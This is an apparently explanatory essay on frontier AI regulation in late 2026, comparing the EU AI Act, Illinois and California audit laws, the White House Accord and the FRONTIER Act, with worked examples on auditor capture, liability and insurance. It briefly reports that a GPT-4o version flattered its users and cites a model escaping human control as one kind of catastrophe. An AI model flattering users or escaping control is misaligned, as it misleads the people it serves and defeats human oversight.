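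Whether the complaint is right depends on how many deaths a delay would prevent and how many it would allow. For example, an AI model that helps doctors choose treatments might prevent 50 deaths a month but have a 2% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would kill 1,000 people. If three more months of testing would cut that chance to 0.5%, waiting would prevent 15 deaths on average but allow 150 that the model would have prevented. An agency that counted only the deaths the model might cause would wrongly wait. If the flaw could kill 20,000 people, waiting would prevent 300 deaths on average and would be the right decision.

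A regulator that compares a product's risks and benefits has to count the benefits, but it can do so without promoting the industry. The US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Fees from drug companies pay for much of the reviewing, but the agency doesn't earn more when a drug sells well. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Minerals Management Service got into trouble because their success depended on the growth of the industries they regulated. One body can probably weigh safety against usefulness if its budget and its officials' careers don't depend on what it decides.

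### Who writes the standard and who checks it

In December 2026 the main arrangements for frontier AI divided the work in very different ways.

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company, within the law and a code of practice | The AI Office, which can test models itself | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; an order to withdraw the model |
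| Illinois SB 315 | The company, on subjects the law lists | An auditor the company hires, every year from 2028 | Penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A state agency, but only for auditors | Auditors with state approval, if a company hires one | The auditor can lose its approval |
| White House Accord | The companies together | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
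| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Congress and a Commerce Department official | Auditors, and licensed verifiers at the largest companies | Daily fines; an order to suspend the model |
| US and UK testing institutes | Nobody, since their tests set no legal limit | Government scientists, if the company agrees | Advice or publication |

Independent experts drafted a code of practice for the European Commission's AI Office in 2025. Companies that sign it write their own safety frameworks and decide how much risk they will accept. They also agree to use outside evaluators, unless a model resembles one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines.

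On paper, the AI Office is the strongest of the checks already in force. But it also has the job of encouraging Europeans to develop and use AI, which gives it a mild version of the AEC's conflict of interest. The conflict may matter less for frontier models because American companies make most of them.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models by agreement with the companies. They can draw on classified government knowledge about weapons, which a private evaluator usually can't. They can also report bad results, as the UK institute did in August after testing a Claude model, but neither can stop a release. Both belong to government departments that want their country's AI industry to grow, so making them regulators without moving them out of those departments would recreate the double mandate of promoting an industry while regulating it.

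In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). An official who finds a danger under such a scheme still has to persuade the company to act.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, but the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

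Each large developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before final passage, the Illinois General Assembly published a version of the bill that required the framework to cover how the developer reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. That is better than a rule that applies only at release, but the company still chooses how much risk to accept.

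The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The company must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor's pay can't depend on the result and that the auditor may see unredacted material.

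These are useful protections, but accountants took decades to develop generally accepted standards, and AI auditors have hardly any. The developer also chooses its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, a little over five hours of revenue for a developer that takes in $5 billion a year. The published summary may worry a company more than the fine, especially if its customers read it.

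### Optional audits in California

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors more than developers. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide what qualifies an auditor as an "independent verification organization". A company may pay such an organisation at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings, but no company has to hire one (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary.

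The agency has to consult working groups that include both engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. This is a sensible way to use the engineers' knowledge, because each engineer has a reason to point out a test that would be too easy for a rival company.

From January 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, bars unregistered auditors from carrying out audits for compliance with state law. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, who can then lose their registration. According to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version forbids them to seek or accept one while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore ask a client for a job as soon as the audit ends, which leaves open a well-known way for companies to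 capture their auditors.

A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of SB 813 in which a state commission would have written the audit standards. Some standards would have tested whether a model met California's legal requirements, and others whether it substantially exceeded them.

A board of this kind already exists for company accounts. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to write standards for auditors of listed companies, inspect their work and punish violations. Until then, the profession had largely policed itself. An AI board would have a harder job because experts still disagree about how to measure the dangers its standards would cover. But it could begin with simple duties, such as requiring auditors to keep their evidence and repeating a sample of their tests.

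### Self-policing under the White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the wording. Each company promises controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. This resembles the three lines model with an outside auditor added, and it would be a large change for xAI.

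The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on the standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common test method. Oil drilling was similar before 2010, when the industry's own association wrote many of the rules, but the Minerals Management Service (MMS) could at least enforce them.

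On 3 December the companies met officials to agree on dates. They promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), which quotes the White House. The board committees should also meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. The first auditors may therefore start work before the standards they audit against are agreed.

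The administration openly prefers this approach. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, and that Trump called the accord "self-policing". Trump has also argued that the United States can't let China take the lead.

Self-policing has the advantage of speed, since six companies can revise a test within weeks of an incident, while a legislature may need years. A company that publicly promised an audit and then lied about it might face a lawsuit for deceiving its customers or investors, but one that openly stops complying faces no penalty under the accord. In Gujarat, even accurate audits changed little at factories that didn't expect to be punished. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

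### The FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that directly addresses how much safety is worth giving up for usefulness. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) treats safeguards as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that involves a danger such as help with a weapon or a model escaping human control, and that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

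Federally licensed private organisations would judge whether the largest developers meet this test. One body would therefore weigh safety against usefulness, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines.

The definition compares only total expected benefits with total expected costs from catastrophes, so a model can pass even if the company omits a worthwhile safeguard. For example, a model with expected benefits of $50 billion and expected catastrophe costs of $20 billion would pass. A $1 billion safeguard that cut the catastrophe costs to $5 billion would raise the net benefit from $30 billion to $44 billion, but the definition alone doesn't require the company to add it. A better rule would also require any further safeguard that is worth its cost. The regulations could include such a rule, because the bill directs an official to set minimum requirements for the companies' frameworks.

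The comparison also allows more danger as models become more useful, even if the people in danger aren't the ones who benefit. And the verifier would need to estimate the benefits, mostly from figures supplied by the developer. An expert on biological weapons may be unable to tell whether a forecast of the model's effect on office work is inflated.

### Licensed verifiers and emergency orders

Fathom, a group that advocates independent verification, supports the bill because it wants verifiers to compete and improve their methods rather than follow one test fixed in law. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". A verifier could lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the company didn't make.

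This gives verifiers a reason to report problems, but disasters happen too rarely to make them careful. Suppose a careless verifier approves ten models a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. If only a disaster exposes its carelessness, it has about a 1% chance of being caught each year, and it can win clients by being easy to satisfy. The official who issues the licences would have to recheck some of the verifiers' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

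That official would be a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, appointed by the commerce secretary. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on preliminary evidence, or for 90 days after a written finding. Renewing the 90-day order would require a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day.

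If the company objects, the secretary has to justify the order at a hearing. The government would have to prove that a model is dangerous, whereas NASA asked for proof that Starliner was safe. Putting this burden on the government is a reasonable protection against a hasty or political order. It also means the verifier needs the right to see unredacted records at any time, because the government could seldom prove its case before an accident without them.

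The Commerce Department exists to help American business, so the bill would give it a double mandate. It already regulates exports of advanced chips, with mixed results. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers' criticism that the department was slow to act when it suspected a large customer of the chip maker Nvidia of smuggling. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. It would be safer to give the power to stop a model to an independent agency with its own budget.

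OpenAI supported mandatory independent audits in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A congressman quoted by Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party audits. The two groups disagree more about which government should be in charge. The July bill would override state laws on frontier safety, including the Illinois audit requirement, possibly before the first audit takes place.

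Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than it is, so Illinois could keep its audits if they were at least as demanding.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Many AI rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argued that the law should instead target companies based on, for example, how much they spend on AI research. Training compute is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do, because developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer or training it on another model's answers. A company's habits also affect every model it makes,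 including those it never releases.

Their approach suits concerns about reporting lines and release reviews, which an inspector can examine only by looking at the company. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach. The bill defines a frontier model by computing power, but a company has to hire a licensed verifier only if, over three years, it has revenue of more than $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion on AI.

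The spending limit can miss a small company with a dangerous model. A start-up that copies a leading model's abilities for $50 million falls below the limit, although its model may be just as able to help with an attack. A law could cover this case by adding a few duties for any model that scores high enough on tests of dangerous abilities.

### What courts can do

Courts also weigh safety against usefulness, usually after harm has occurred. In an American negligence case, a judge may ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The $1 billion safeguard in the earlier example would have prevented $15 billion of expected harm, so a company that left it out would probably be negligent, even though its model met the FRONTIER Act's definition. Liability therefore complements a standard based only on totals.

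But a company can't pay more than it owns, and victims don't always win. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the developer would be bankrupt after paying $40 billion, and the victims have an even chance of proving their case. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $200 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the danger, although society as a whole would benefit from spending up to $1 billion.

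Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap. Since 1957, US law has required nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance. Operators must now also share the costs of a large accident, but the law caps what they owe. An insurer would have its own reason to inspect an AI company, though it would struggle to set a premium for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

Victims also have to prove what went wrong. Someone whose employer loses its records in a cyberattack may never learn which model helped the attackers, and the developer holds the logs that could show it. An attorney general has more power to get such logs, and can ask a court to order changes before anyone proves a large loss, as California is doing in its case against OpenAI.

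Audits can help here if courts don't treat them as a complete defense. Under SB 813, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. That seems right, because an audit that guaranteed victory in court would give companies a strong reason to hire lenient auditors. A smaller remaining danger is that a company may avoid asking its auditor hard questions in writing if the answers could later appear in court.

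### What customers can do

A company loses customers over a useless product much sooner than courts punish it for a dangerous one. Suppose a chatbot has a million subscribers paying $20 a month each, and a stricter filter annoys 2% of them enough to leave. The company loses $400,000 a month, or $4.8 million a year, and its managers will see the loss in the next figures. If the filter prevents one incident a year that would do $10 million of damage to outsiders, it is probably worth having. But the company gains from installing the filter only if it expects courts or regulators to make it pay for more than 48% of the damage.

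Business customers can demand more. A bank can require an audit report before it buys an AI agent that will have access to its systems. This protects outsiders only when their interests match the bank's. The bank will care whether the agent deletes its records, but it has less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon. Customers also don't always object to what harms them. Many liked the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

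AI companies constantly hear from customers who want models to refuse less and arrive sooner. An outside body that leans towards safety may partly correct the balance, which would weaken the objection that a safety-only agency ignores the harm caused by delay. But customers can complain only about products they have tried. Patients who would have benefited from a medical model that a regulator delayed will probably never know about it, so somebody else has to estimate how much the delay harmed them.
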